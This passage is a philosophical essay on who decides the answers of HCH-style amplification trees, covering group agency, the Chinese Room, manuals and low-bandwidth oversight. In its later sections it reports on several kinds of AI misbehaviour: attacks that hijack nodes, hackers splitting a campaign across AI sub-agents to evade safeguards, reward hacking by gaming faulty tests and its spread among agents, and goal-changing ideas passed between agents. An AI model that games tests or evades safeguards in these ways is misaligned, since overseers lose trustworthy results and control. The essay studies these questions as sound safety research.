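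Both kinds of tree have states that represent the world. When the cost node reports that design B is cheaper, the root relies on this as a fact about the designs. In weak HCH, the report is a message from one node to another, which the root uses once. If the same city asks about bus depots the next day, a new tree starts with no record of any earlier cost estimate. Strong HCH with a shared memory has something closer to beliefs, because one branch can rely on what another recorded, or correct it. These states last beyond the final answer only if somebody keeps the memory.

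Aims are harder to find in a tree. The transit tree works towards choosing a design because someone gave it that question and because its nodes follow a standing instruction to help whoever asked. That doesn't disqualify the tree, since companies get their first aims from their founders. But a company's board can later adopt a new aim, such as running hotels instead of ferries, and pursue it for thirty years. In weak HCH each Hugh has his own aims and may ignore the question for something more important, but nodes in different branches have no way to adopt a new aim together. In strong HCH they could agree on one and write it where everyone would see it, and it would then guide the rest of the work much as a board's resolution does.

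Weak HCH is limited in its rationality because a participant can notice a contradiction only if the conflicting answers reach that same person, so a conflict between discount rates of 2% and 6% may go unnoticed. In strong HCH, a participant might find both rates in the shared memory and ask the two Hughs to settle on one. Weak HCH therefore meets List and Pettit's conditions only in a minimal sense, for the length of one question and with an aim set from outside. Strong HCH can meet them properly while it runs, provided its members use the memory to maintain a single set of views.

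Pettit set a higher standard for responsibility in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). An agent is fit to be held responsible only if it faces a significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. It must also have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and enough control to choose on the basis of that judgment. Pettit thinks some organised groups meet all three conditions.

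A tree that picks a transit design faces a significant choice, whichever kind of HCH it is, because one of the designs may leave a poor neighbourhood without a bus. If an official can overrule the tree, it chooses what to recommend, and that choice still matters. A tree that multiplies 351 by 5,019 doesn't normally face a significant choice.

Understanding depends more on the structure of the tree. List and Pettit hold that a group can make value judgments if its members can put questions of value before it. Any node can do this, for example by asking whether it would be fair to close the eastern line. In weak HCH, the helper who receives that question has only the passenger figures that the asker included. The tree as a whole has plenty of evidence about the eastern line, but its judgment about fairness may use very little of it. In strong HCH, the helper can look up the figures or ask the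 person who compiled them what is missing.

Weak HCH does worst on control. A helper who realises that one of the tunnels would flood can warn only the node that asked, which may leave the warning out of its summary. The root can change the answer based on its own judgment, but a helper's judgment can change it only by reaching the root. This looks like control by the root, with advice from the rest of the tree. In strong HCH the helper can warn the root directly or leave a note for everyone. That would amount to control by the group if there were also a rule for when members disagree, such as a vote or a right to halt the work.

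Pettit's conditions concern the moment of choice, so the members' vanishing afterwards doesn't affect whether the group was responsible. A thief who dies the next day was still responsible for the theft. But their vanishing does matter for answerability. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organisations can bear responsibility that doesn't reduce to their members' responsibility, and that recognising this may help where the individuals' shares of blame seem too small for the harm. If a bus company harms people and all its staff have left by the time the victims complain, the company can still open its files, apologise and pay. Weak HCH leaves at most a transcript. The residents could put their complaint to a new tree, but the new Hughs would know no more about the decision than a stranger who had read the transcript.

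Strong HCH could do better, because an investigator with the right pointer could ask the Hugh who chose 2% why he chose it. That Hugh could explain the rate, but he might never have heard of the eastern line.

### Translating Portuguese in a stadium

A critic might grant that a tree can have states that function as beliefs and still object that nothing in it understands the question. This objection usually draws on a thought experiment in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches shapes according to the rules to produce answers that a native speaker might have written, although he doesn't know a word of Chinese. Since he does everything that a computer running the same program would do, Searle concluded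 that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

The systems reply to Searle's Chinese room argument holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the written symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that this begs the question, since a system inside the man's head might understand something that he doesn't.

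The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had told a similar story in "The Game" (1961), with a crowd in place of the man. hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle’s 1980 discussion* (2018) contains an English translation. Professor Zarubin seats 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium and gives them rules for passing binary numbers to their neighbours. The narrator has to listen for a number and pass on only its first four digits. The game lasts for hours in the heat, and nobody can see the point of it.

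The next day Zarubin asks whether anyone speaks Portuguese. Nobody does, but together they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian by carrying out the program of a Soviet computer called the Ural. The Georgian delegates served as its memory, the Ukrainians held the rules of grammar, and the Russians kept the dictionary. Zarubin takes this as proof that machines can't think. One delegate, Anton Golovin, objects that no single neuron has thoughts either, and that many neurons produce a thought together. Zarubin asks whether the air above the stadium was full of "machine superthoughts" that the participants knew nothing about, and Golovin sits down. Golovin's objection is essentially the systems reply, made nineteen years before Searle's paper.

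Golovin gave up too easily, because Zarubin's joke would work equally well against brains. As *John Searle’s Chinese Room, and Its Predecessor* points out, Searle and Dneprov both conclude that computers can't think. Their stories show only that a system can do something that normally takes understanding even though none of the people in it understands what they are doing. The stories don't settle whether the system itself understands, which is what the two sides dispute.

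They bear even less on deciding. Zarubin's rules fixed the translation in advance, so the delegates had nothing to settle, whereas the choice between two transit designs can remain open after all the facts are known. Deciding and understanding can also occur without each other. A company's directors may decide to buy a chip manufacturer without understanding how chips work, and a translator may understand a ransom note without deciding anything about the ransom. So even if the stadium as a whole did understand Portuguese, it might not have decided anything.

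In the story, a student from Saratov gets bored and leaves early, so the narrator has to pass his numbers to somebody else. As a result, the last word of the translation comes out as "ekkedt" instead of "effort". The student had control over the output in the minimal sense that her choice changed it. But it would be strange to call the misspelling her decision, since she didn't know there was a word to misspell. The helper who picks a discount rate without knowing about the transit project is in a somewhat similar position, although he at least knows he is picking a discount rate.

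That difference limits the comparison. Most nodes in the transit tree read a question in ordinary language and use their judgment to answer it, as members of a committee would. The participants most like Dneprov's mathematicians are those who pass along pointers they never open or carry out a single step of a Turing machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Christiano's proposal, has also used the Chinese Room against it.

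### Papers with thousands of authors

Large scientific collaborations face a version of this problem. In 2015 the two biggest experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors. In such experiments, one team calibrates a detector, another estimates the background noise, and the published number depends on both. List cites the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's study of how these experiments divide labour, expertise and authority, and compares the arrangement to the distributed premise-based procedure.

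Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg, in *Making an Author in Radically Collaborative Research* (2018), doubt that research always has an author when it involves so many specialities and sites that no participant can assess the whole. People at each site have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how bad they think different mistakes would be. In a drug trial, a doctor who worries about missing a side effect may report a borderline case that a doctor at another hospital would leave out. Once the results are pooled, nobody may be able to reconstruct all of these choices, let alone defend them.

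The transit tree has the same problem with its discount rate. If Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg are right, a group of contributors is not necessarily an author, because an author should be able to say why the paper's claims are justified, and the contributors can't do that even together unless something connects what they know. In related work, they suggest that no one can be accountable for a collaboration's results until the collaboration has a model of itself that includes its members' interests and values as well as its methods.

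Other philosophers are more willing to recognise collective authors. The disagreement may be partly about what authorship is for. *What's the point of authors?* distinguishes five functions of authorship: allocating credit, constructing a speaker, helping readers judge credibility, supporting accountability and creating an intellectual marketplace. A group can perform some of these better than others. The ATLAS Collaboration, which runs one of the experiments at CERN, works well as a speaker, since readers can attribute a claim to it and notice if it later contradicts itself. It works badly for giving credit to a young physicist who needs a job. *When Authorship Isn't Enough*, which draws on interviews with high-energy physicists, describes a mismatch between collaborations that increasingly resemble organisations and a scientific system that focuses on individuals.

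Unlike a tree, the CERN experiments also circulate a draft to the whole collaboration before publication, and any member can comment on it. A physicist who thinks the background estimate is being misused can say so. Given a similar chance, Ben and Cleo would have objected that neither of them believed the residents were in danger. Those who run a tree could send the proposed answer back down for comments, but its members would then have to learn what their work was for, and the point of the design was that they could do the work without knowing.

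### What it means to say "we solved it"

Most arguments for the collective view start from how people ordinarily talk. If a tree with a billion participants derives general relativity and no participant could have done it alone, it seems natural to say that the group solved the problem. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, accepts that statement but denies that it commits anyone to believing in a group mind.

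Ludwig bases his argument on what such sentences mean. "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us gave a performance, perhaps at separate auditions, or that there was one performance and each of us was an agent of it. Only individuals appear as agents on either reading. The same is true of "we lifted the piano", even if none of us could have lifted it alone, and of "we solved the crossword", which on the collective reading means that there was a single event of solving and each of us contributed to it. If the collective reading also implied an extra agent, two people could never sing a duet, because there would always be a third singer.

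Ludwig thinks that arguments for group minds often rely on a bad inference. They infer that because an individual would need a sophisticated ability to reason to solve a problem, a group that solves it has that ability. By the same logic, a group that lifts a piano would be an agent in addition to its members, because one person who lifted it would be an agent.

One of Ludwig's examples is very close to a tree. Three people work on a problem that none of them could solve alone. The first devotes a lifetime to it, the second takes over where the first stopped, and the third finishes it. "They solved the problem" is true. But the three never existed at the same time, so it is hard to see when the group could have been thinking about it. All the thinking took place in individual heads. Weak HCH resembles this case, and Ought's plan to give a workspace to a new person after every reply resembles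 it even more closely.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because a parliament may take decades to settle a constitutional question, and people still speak of what the parliament decided even though all of its original members have died. Ludwig could answer that this phrase makes sense because a parliament has continuing rules and offices. Weak HCH also has rules, but it has no office that lasts longer than one answer.

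Ludwig allows that a group could in principle have a mind, and concludes only that the usual examples of shared problem solving don't show that any group has one. He mentions the discursive dilemma but sets it aside, because his target is the argument from the division of labour. His reply therefore counters the simple argument for the collective view, that the tree did something none of its members could do. It doesn't address cases where the tree reaches a conclusion that all of its helpers reject. An individualist can still explain such a conclusion by listing who answered what and how the root combined the answers, but the list won't include anyone at the lower levels who believed it.

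Another difficulty in applying Ludwig's account to a tree is that he holds that people do something together intentionally only if they intend to do it together, in accordance with a shared plan. In one of his examples, walkers who wear efficient paths into a university lawn haven't solved the problem of where to put the paths, because none of them was trying to. The helper who estimates maintenance costs isn't trying to choose a transit design and may not know that there is a choice. So "we chose design B" would be true of the whole tree only in the sense that everyone contributed. Only the few people near the top who knew what the question was would have chosen it together intentionally.

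In *Massively Shared Agency* (2014), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argues that people can act together if they share a plan, even if they don't share its aim. He wanted to explain how people can act together in large organisations, where many are indifferent or even hostile to the organisation's goals. They share a plan when someone has designed it at least partly with the group in mind, the members can find out what it requires, and each accepts his or her own part and lets the others do theirs. Suppose the owner of a house hires one man to scrape off the old paint and another to put on the new. Neither cares about the house as long as he gets his wages, but if each follows the plan, they have painted the house together.

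A tree can meet these conditions. Its members know that they are helping to answer somebody's question, they accept the rules for splitting questions and combining answers, and they don't interfere with other branches. The maintenance helper can then take part in choosing a transit design without wanting either design, though it is less clear that he can do so if he has no way of finding out that a choice is being made. Shapiro's account doesn't require the members of a group to decide for themselves what they are trying to achieve. The two men painted the house, but the owner was the one who wanted it painted and picked the colour.

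## The view that the answer belongs to whoever designed the scheme

The designers of a tree can control much more than the owner of the house did in Shapiro's example. They can specify which subquestions a participant should ask about each kind of question, and how to combine the replies, in such detail that the participant has little to do except follow the rules. On the third view, whoever wrote those rules decided the answer.

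### A worker, a table and a manual

William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, thought that people could trust HCH for the wrong reasons, depending on whom they imagined at the nodes. They might imagine Bob, who works on Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs) and decides for himself how to split each question. Anyone who trusts this tree is trusting Bob, who means well, thinks in human concepts, and writes messages in plain language that other people can check.

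Saunders also imagined a tree with no Bob. A team of safety researchers led by Alice writes a table of 100 million queries that they believe cover all human reasoning. Next to each query, they put the subquestions to ask and simple code for combining the replies. Each node just looks up its question in the table.

Saunders placed the overseer's manual between these two. Alice's team writes instructions for splitting questions and hires Bob to apply them. They have run many experiments with people like him, so they know what he will do with the manual, and they monitor his work. Saunders regards Bob as a compressed lookup table, needed only because the full table would be too long to write. Similarly, nobody could list German translations of every possible ten-word English sentence, but a trained translator can translate any such sentence on request.

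In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a hand-written program split all the questions into subquestions, though Christiano and Amodei expected later versions to include feedback from people.

Saunders, writing about safety, doubted that a large tree of ordinary, well-meaning Bobs would stay safe, because it might hand control to a dangerous process, deliberately or by accident. With a table or a manual, the reasons for trusting the tree are the team's knowledge, proofs and tests, much more than Bob's good intentions.

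Making the tree safe doesn't by itself make Alice's team the author of the answer. The team makes the tree safe by deciding what it asks and how each reply counts, and those decisions also affect the answer. If the manual contains a rule to discount future costs at 2% a year, the team has put its own judgment into the choice between the two transit designs. If the rule is to ask the official who commissioned the work which rate to use, the team has kept its judgment out. Both rules might be equally safe, so authorship depends on what the rules contain.

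### Why the inputs are restricted

Christiano himself moved towards tables and manuals for security reasons, though they may sound like a caricature of HCH. He supposed that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Combining several copies of him should guard against this, since they are very unlikely to all have such a day at once. But copies don't protect against what Christiano calls an attack, an input that reliably makes its reader stop cooperating. A clever argument that would persuade one copy to sabotage the work would persuade the others too. Blackmail might also work, and the first copy to give in could pass the attack on to others.

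Christiano proposes preventing attacks by breaking every question into pieces too simple to contain one. Saunders calls this low-bandwidth oversight. Each node may read only inputs from a small, fixed set, including both its question and the replies it receives. Anything longer passes through as a pointer. Under high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between fifteen minutes and a day and can read as much as time allows.

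Christiano felt fairly safe with a set of 10⁸ possible inputs and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ different two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. People could test about 10⁸ inputs. Someone who makes up a query every thirty seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. Christiano guessed that people trying to find attacks would find them between ten and a thousand times as often as a random search would. Ten people could therefore match between 20 million and two billion random tests in a year.

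Saunders also pointed out that if a person can only receive 10⁸ different inputs, somebody could record the person's response to each one and use the record instead. Anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do some task should therefore doubt that a low-bandwidth tree of people could do it. In such a tree, a lookup table could replace Hugh, whose presence at every node was the main reason for calling the answer his.

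This argument shows that a table could do Hugh's job, but it leaves open whose judgments the table contains. If Hugh filled in every row himself, the judgments would be his, just as a will expresses the wishes of someone who has died. But at 200,000 rows a year, he would need 500 years. In practice, a team would have to fill in the table or write rules that generate the rows, and then many of the judgments would be the team's.

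Christiano thought a low-bandwidth tree would need a "core" for reasoning, a limited set of simple questions and responses from which people could build up everything else. He thought that if amplification works well, it is about equally likely to use an explicit core that researchers understand or a messy one learned from people. The designers have a much better claim to the answer if the core is explicit, because a messy core is mostly a record of how other people think.

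### Running a tree on very small messages

Meta-execution is Christiano's proposal for getting large results out of such small inputs. The designers ask an agent to carry out the steps of a decision process instead of asking it what to do. The basic unit is a message, made up of a little text and some pointers to other messages or to agents. The opening message might contain the question of what an agent in a certain state should do after receiving a certain input, with pointers in place of both the state and the input.

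The agent can open a pointer, create another agent, send a message and read the reply, or finish by sending its own reply. Each time it opens or sends something, it uses one operation from its budget, which might start at a billion.

Suppose an agent has to sort a list too long for it to read. It can ask one helper for the smallest item and another for the list without that item. Each reply comes back as a pointer. The agent then asks a third helper to sort the shorter list, and answers with a message that puts the smallest item in front of the sorted remainder, without ever seeing the list. If the overall system has to produce text, an agent can ask for the first character, then for that character's code number, and then whether the number is zero and whether it is odd or even, until every question has a yes-or-no answer.

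A reader who responded to Christiano's call for criticisms observed that meta-execution, like strong HCH, could apparently run any computer program if it had suitable agents. The messages, pointers and budgets therefore don't restrict what the tree might conclude, except by limiting its resources. The same machinery could run a procedure that always recommends the cheaper transit design or one that always recommends the design with more stops, depending on how the agents respond to each kind of message. Under a complete manual, the designers have written those responses.

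The reader made this observation as a warning, however. If the agents' rules are general enough, a malicious question could contain a program of its own, and the agents would run it one harmless-looking step at a time. The answer would then express the judgment of whoever wrote the question. The designers would be answerable for leaving the scheme open to this attack, but they would no longer control the answer. Saunders added that restricting what each node sees may make such a question harder to detect, so the tree as a whole could lose some of the security that its nodes gain.

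### Two ways to split one question

Even when every node answers correctly, the final answer can depend on how the designers split the question. Christiano and Saunders both showed how a reasonable-looking split can go wrong, using the question of what an assistant should do for its user. Suppose Maria is away on a long trip, and a dealer offers €500 for the piano she inherited from her aunt. A tree used to manage her affairs receives the question "What should we do about the piano?"

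Under one manual, the root asks "What does Maria want?" and then "What action is best according to those values?" A helper who has read her letters correctly replies that she would rather have the money and the space than the piano. Another helper works out that the tree should accept at once, because reaching Maria would take a day and the dealer would then pay €20 less. The root's answer is to sell the piano.

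Under a different manual, the root asks the same opening question and gets the same reply. It then asks, "Given that this is our best guess about what Maria wants, what should we do?" The next helper has to consider that the guess might be wrong. Suppose the guess is 90% likely to be right given the evidence, and selling the piano against her wishes would be as bad for her as losing €3,000. Selling now is worth 0.9 × €500 − 0.1 × €3,000, or €150 on average. Asking her first is worth 0.9 × €480, or €432, since the tree can keep the piano if she wants it. So the root replies that they should ask Maria.

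Neither tree contains a wrong answer. The helpers in both had the same evidence about Maria and described her wishes the same way. The verdicts differ only because the designers worded the next question differently.

Wei Dai, who has written several criticisms of Christiano's approach, assumed that a description of the user's values would include any uncertainty about them. Both manuals would then lead the tree to ask Maria. In the discussion of Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano replied that the tree also has to keep track of the fact that these are supposed to be her values. If the guess is 99.9% likely to be right, selling at once is worth about €497 on average and asking first only about €480, so a helper who only compares these averages will sell. A helper whose manual emphasises keeping the user in control may still ask, because the piano is Maria's. In the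 same discussion, Christiano recommended never asking just for the fastest way to make the user some toast, but asking for the fastest corrigible way or also asking about the pros and cons of each method.

One could object that the first manual is simply bad. Christiano thought that "What behavior is best according to those values?" was the wrong question. If so, designers who choose the better wording are only avoiding an error, not deciding what happens to the piano.

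But some of the designers' choices, including the order of the questions, have no such right answer. In *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* (2004), List studied decisions in which earlier answers constrain later ones. Suppose Bob is inclined to think that the city must keep its promises, that closing the eastern line would break one, and that the city may close the line. He can't consistently hold all three. If the manual puts the questions about promises first, Bob will conclude that the line must stay open. If it starts with the closure, he will approve it and then have to give up one of his other opinions.

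List proved that the order of the questions affects the outcome exactly when the person or group deciding violates certain conditions of rationality, and that groups sometimes can't avoid violating them. When the order matters, a designer who knew Bob's inclinations could arrange the questions to get either verdict without telling him anything false. A designer couldn't manipulate a perfectly consistent Hugh this way, but real people are less consistent. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the same model to explain why people choose differently when the same options are described in different words. Filling the tree with copies of one person wouldn't help, because a description that misled one copy would probably mislead the others.

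### Student grants and speeding fines

Something similar has happened in government offices. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials once judged every student grant application individually. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

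Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff mostly typed in the students' forms, and a person reviewed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the officials' discretion had passed to the lawyers, system designers and IT experts who turned the law into decision trees. They had to choose definitions and settle the meaning of vague terms. An administrative court later rejected their translation of the rules on travel expenses.

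The official with the button is in much the same position as Bob with a detailed manual. The travel expenses case also supports the third view, because the court objected to a general reading of the law that the designers had built into the system, not to a clerk's treatment of a particular student. But the Dutch designers were at least interpreting a law that parliament had passed, whereas Alice's team might have nobody above it.

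### What a detailed manual leaves open

Defenders of the other views can reply that designers don't know what the answers will be. The programmer of a chess computer doesn't choose its moves, and may well lose to it. But this reply doesn't work when the designers write the answers themselves, as in an example from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write out every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, so that their machine can always look up a suitable response. He concluded that "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers". If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its use of language, not its inner workings, but a programmer would still have thought of the pun.

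Block didn't think this was true of every machine. If programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped produce it. A chess program that searches for good moves is closer to such a machine than to the conversation machine.

Alice's table falls somewhere in between. A member of the team wrote each row, as one of Block's programmers wrote the pun. But a row contains a way of splitting a question, and the final answer may depend on thousands of rows in a combination that nobody on the team considered. Adding rows can therefore make the answers harder to foresee, so the length of the manual alone does not refute the chess reply.

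The reply is weaker when the rules are more specific about values. If the manual fixes the discount rate at 2%, Alice can predict that the tree will rate designs with low running costs more highly than it would at 6%, even if she has never seen a transit plan. She has favoured every design like B, though she hasn't chosen B itself. If the team also writes down the answers, it has built Block's machine, and the reply fails completely.

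Another reply is that people notice mistakes. Saunders pointed out that a worker can recognise a spelling error and answer the question as intended, while a table may have no row for the misspelt version. This ability was part of the original appeal of Christiano's approach, which the researcher Daniel Dewey liked because it aimed to learn reasoning that people would endorse, instead of relying on researchers to foresee and solve every important problem. But Saunders conceded that a worker under low-bandwidth oversight can notice little. The designers could also add rows for common misspellings and many extra questions to check for errors.

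Wei Dai thought the restrictions would do more damage than that. A good translator can't explain everything they know about a language, and can use much of that knowledge only when they see the whole sentence. Christiano accepted that splitting up the sentence would make the translation worse. According to *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, the same applies to knowing what someone means by a request and how to help them, so workers who see only fragments will be too literal and lack independent judgment. Dai asked whether they would be anything more than "human transistors". Christiano answered that even people who see only small inputs can express far more than hand-coded rules can.

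Christiano may be right about what people can do, but Bob also needs a reason to look for mistakes and permission to depart from the manual. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study of expert systems in public agencies, which found most errors where the system gave officials only partial support, because the officials relied on it too heavily. A worker with fifteen minutes and a few pages of advice might well catch a bad split, but someone who sees two words and has a rule for every case probably won't, and the team monitoring his work may treat any departure from the rule as an error.

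The remaining reply is that writing a procedure is different from deciding a case. A parliament that sets the penalty for theft, for example, hasn't convicted anyone. Bovens and Zouridis accept this distinction and treat the designers' power as a kind of rule-making, which calls for political control more than for appeals in individual cases.

Their account of Dutch speeding fines shows how little the distinction can mean. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends out a fixed fine. Drivers can still appeal to the prosecutor, but a missing sign no longer lowers the amount. The people who wrote the rules set the fine for each speed in advance, without knowing who the driver would be. Alice's team may likewise have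 settled most of a transit question before anyone asks it, if the rules leave nothing to weigh once the facts are known.

A procedure leaves decisions to be made in individual cases only if somebody can judge whether its rules fit. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which allow people to raise circumstances that the system ignores. They also want agencies to publish their decision trees so that people can ask the designers to justify them. A factored-cognition or HCH tree could have a similar clause. Any node could return a question that the manual handles badly, and a person who could see the whole problem would decide it.

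Designers can also choose to leave a decision to the person it affects. The team whose manual led the tree to consult Maria decided that she should have a say before anyone sold her piano, and she can still turn down the €500.

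## The view that the answer is nobody's decision

A hardship clause needs somebody who can see the whole problem, and a large tree may not contain such a person. On the fourth view, this absence is normal, and nobody in the tree chose the answer it returns.

### People who live for a day

Yudkowsky came close to this view while arguing with Christiano about safety. He asked what the full tree would look like before anyone trained a model to imitate it. Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, while nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment.

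He argued that a person's values affect only what that person understands. A chemist who would never help make a poison can refuse if she recognises the recipe, but not if the work reaches her as a page of multiplication. If nobody in the tree knows which actions lead to which consequences, nobody's values can guide the choice between them. Searle's room might answer in fluent Chinese, but the man inside couldn't use it to order his favourite dish. Letting people break the rules wouldn't help either, because good people operating the parts of a Turing machine could write a different symbol but wouldn't know which one would improve the result.

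Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In his example, each participant starts the day knowing only arithmetic and understands algebra by the evening. Some ideas from calculus, such as acceleration, have everyday counterparts, but Yudkowsky knew of none that would let a person without calculus use this method in a design, let alone invent it. He thought such people could produce it only by carrying out the individual steps of a program much more intelligent than they were. They also couldn't tell whether the tree was using the method for good or evil.

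He didn't think every large group had this problem, and he expected a civilisation of long-lived Christianos to do well. The trouble came from the one-day limit, which Christiano needed because training takes a great many examples of people's work, and nobody could collect enough if each took a month.

Christiano replied that he thought specific optimisation pressures made systems dangerous. He planned to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them in a way that increased ability without adding such pressures, and repeat the process. He said his case had never relied on the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole, and he granted that well-meaning agents could together carry out a dangerous optimisation, in which case the scheme would have failed. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether cognitive work decomposes, and he hoped to settle that question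 by trying simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

This reply is about safety, so someone who holds the fourth view could accept all of it. A tree that multiplies two numbers contains no dangerous optimisation, but that doesn't mean anyone in it decided anything.

Yudkowsky's argument also supports the fourth view less than it seems to. His example is a technical problem that none of the participants can follow, but the person who picks a discount rate for the transit tree knows what a discount rate is. That person's values affect the answer even if they never learn how. People can also act on their values in matters they don't understand by choosing whom to trust, as a patient does when looking for an honest surgeon.

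The participants' ignorance also doesn't rule out a decision by somebody else. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that split a cyber campaign among AI sub-agents to get past their safeguards. One of Anderson's lessons is that safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups, which is close to Yudkowsky's point. But the hackers decided on the campaign, however little each sub-agent knew about it.

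### Which messages reach the root

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who thinks HCH is hopeless, has a different reason for doubting that anyone in a huge tree controls its answer. Somewhere far down, a participant ignores the question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the argument is gripping enough, each reader passes it up to the next. In an enormous tree this will happen many times, and people will have to choose which messages to pass on. The root therefore receives the messages that were best at getting people to pass them on, even if everyone involved is honest and trying to help.

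Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. In the ten-level tree from the comments on HCH, a billion people work on the bottom level. Suppose one in a million of them writes such a message, which makes 1,000 messages, and each has to get past eight people to reach the root. If readers pass on 990 of them only one time in ten, the chance that any of those 990 arrives is about one in 100,000. If the other ten are so gripping that readers pass them on nine times in ten, about four will arrive. The root would see almost only gripping messages, whether or not they were true.

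A message that changes the root's answer in this way has an author, but neither the author nor any of the eight people who passed it on chose it from the 1,000, and most of those eight saw only a few of the others. It reached the root without anyone deciding that it should, much as a joke becomes popular.

Wei Dai objected that Wentworth was relying on intuitions about human organisations. Economic theories of why large firms exist and why markets are inefficient assume that people want different things. If everyone had the same goal, most of the inefficiencies in those theories would disappear. Copies of one person with one goal would also have much less reason than people in real organisations to claim more credit than they deserve.

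Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thought that even when nobody was cheating, people lacked the information to work out easily who had contributed what. People also tend to leave out evidence against their own answers by reflex, and an answer without its counterevidence probably gets further up the tree.

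Another participant in the discussion supported him with a story about a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends, until they replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. Although they all trusted one another to report honestly, the charge still saved them a lot of arguing, because each of them could see from it how much a risk harmed the others. Dai wasn't persuaded that this mattered much for HCH, which in theory has unlimited free labour for such problems.

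Dai's objection is a good one against the claim that HCH would fail in all the ways bureaucracies do, but it is weaker against the selection argument, which doesn't depend on a conflict of interest. Using copies may make selection worse, for the same reason that copies don't protect against the attacks Christiano feared. But Hugh might know about the danger. Wentworth didn't expect selection to cripple a society of copies of himself, since they would be looking out for it, though he wasn't confident of this and was more pessimistic about most other people. He also thought that being able to run experiments would help a lot, because a gripping claim could then fail a test.

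### Cheating among AI agents

Experiments on AI agents give some idea of how readily bad behaviour spreads between participants who can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty visible test, which every correct program failed. Their instructions were not to write code that singled out particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

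In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents from the same model into teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

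In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Over three more rounds, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

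These agents were peers looking at each other's work. No message had to pass up a tree or compete with others for a reader's attention, so the study doesn't test Wentworth's mechanism directly. The shared record most resembles the shared memory in strong HCH. Weak HCH is closer to an experiment in which one agent wrote notes and a fresh agent tackled a new problem using only those notes. In that experiment, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not, so most of the effect had disappeared. The cheats also helped the agents who copied them by showing how to pass a test that honest code always failed, while a false but gripping argument offers no such help.

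*Mind Viruses* (2026) is closer to what Wentworth described. It studies ideas and goals that AI agents persuade one another to adopt through ordinary messages. Agents can also write these ideas into files, so the ideas survive when the agents' working memory is cleared. Such an idea can end up changing the goal of the whole system. But the ideas did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them, which gives some support to Wentworth's hope that alert copies would resist.

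Neither study shows that nobody made a decision. In the first of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote original code instead of pasting in what it had seen. If agents can make decisions at all, each of them decided to cheat, though nobody decided that 30% of a network should cheat.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in 1980, long before anyone proposed HCH, and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), Thompson argues that the two usual solutions, assigning responsibility through the hierarchy or to the group as a whole, are inadequate. He instead considers what each person did, and holds people responsible for an outcome insofar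 as they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

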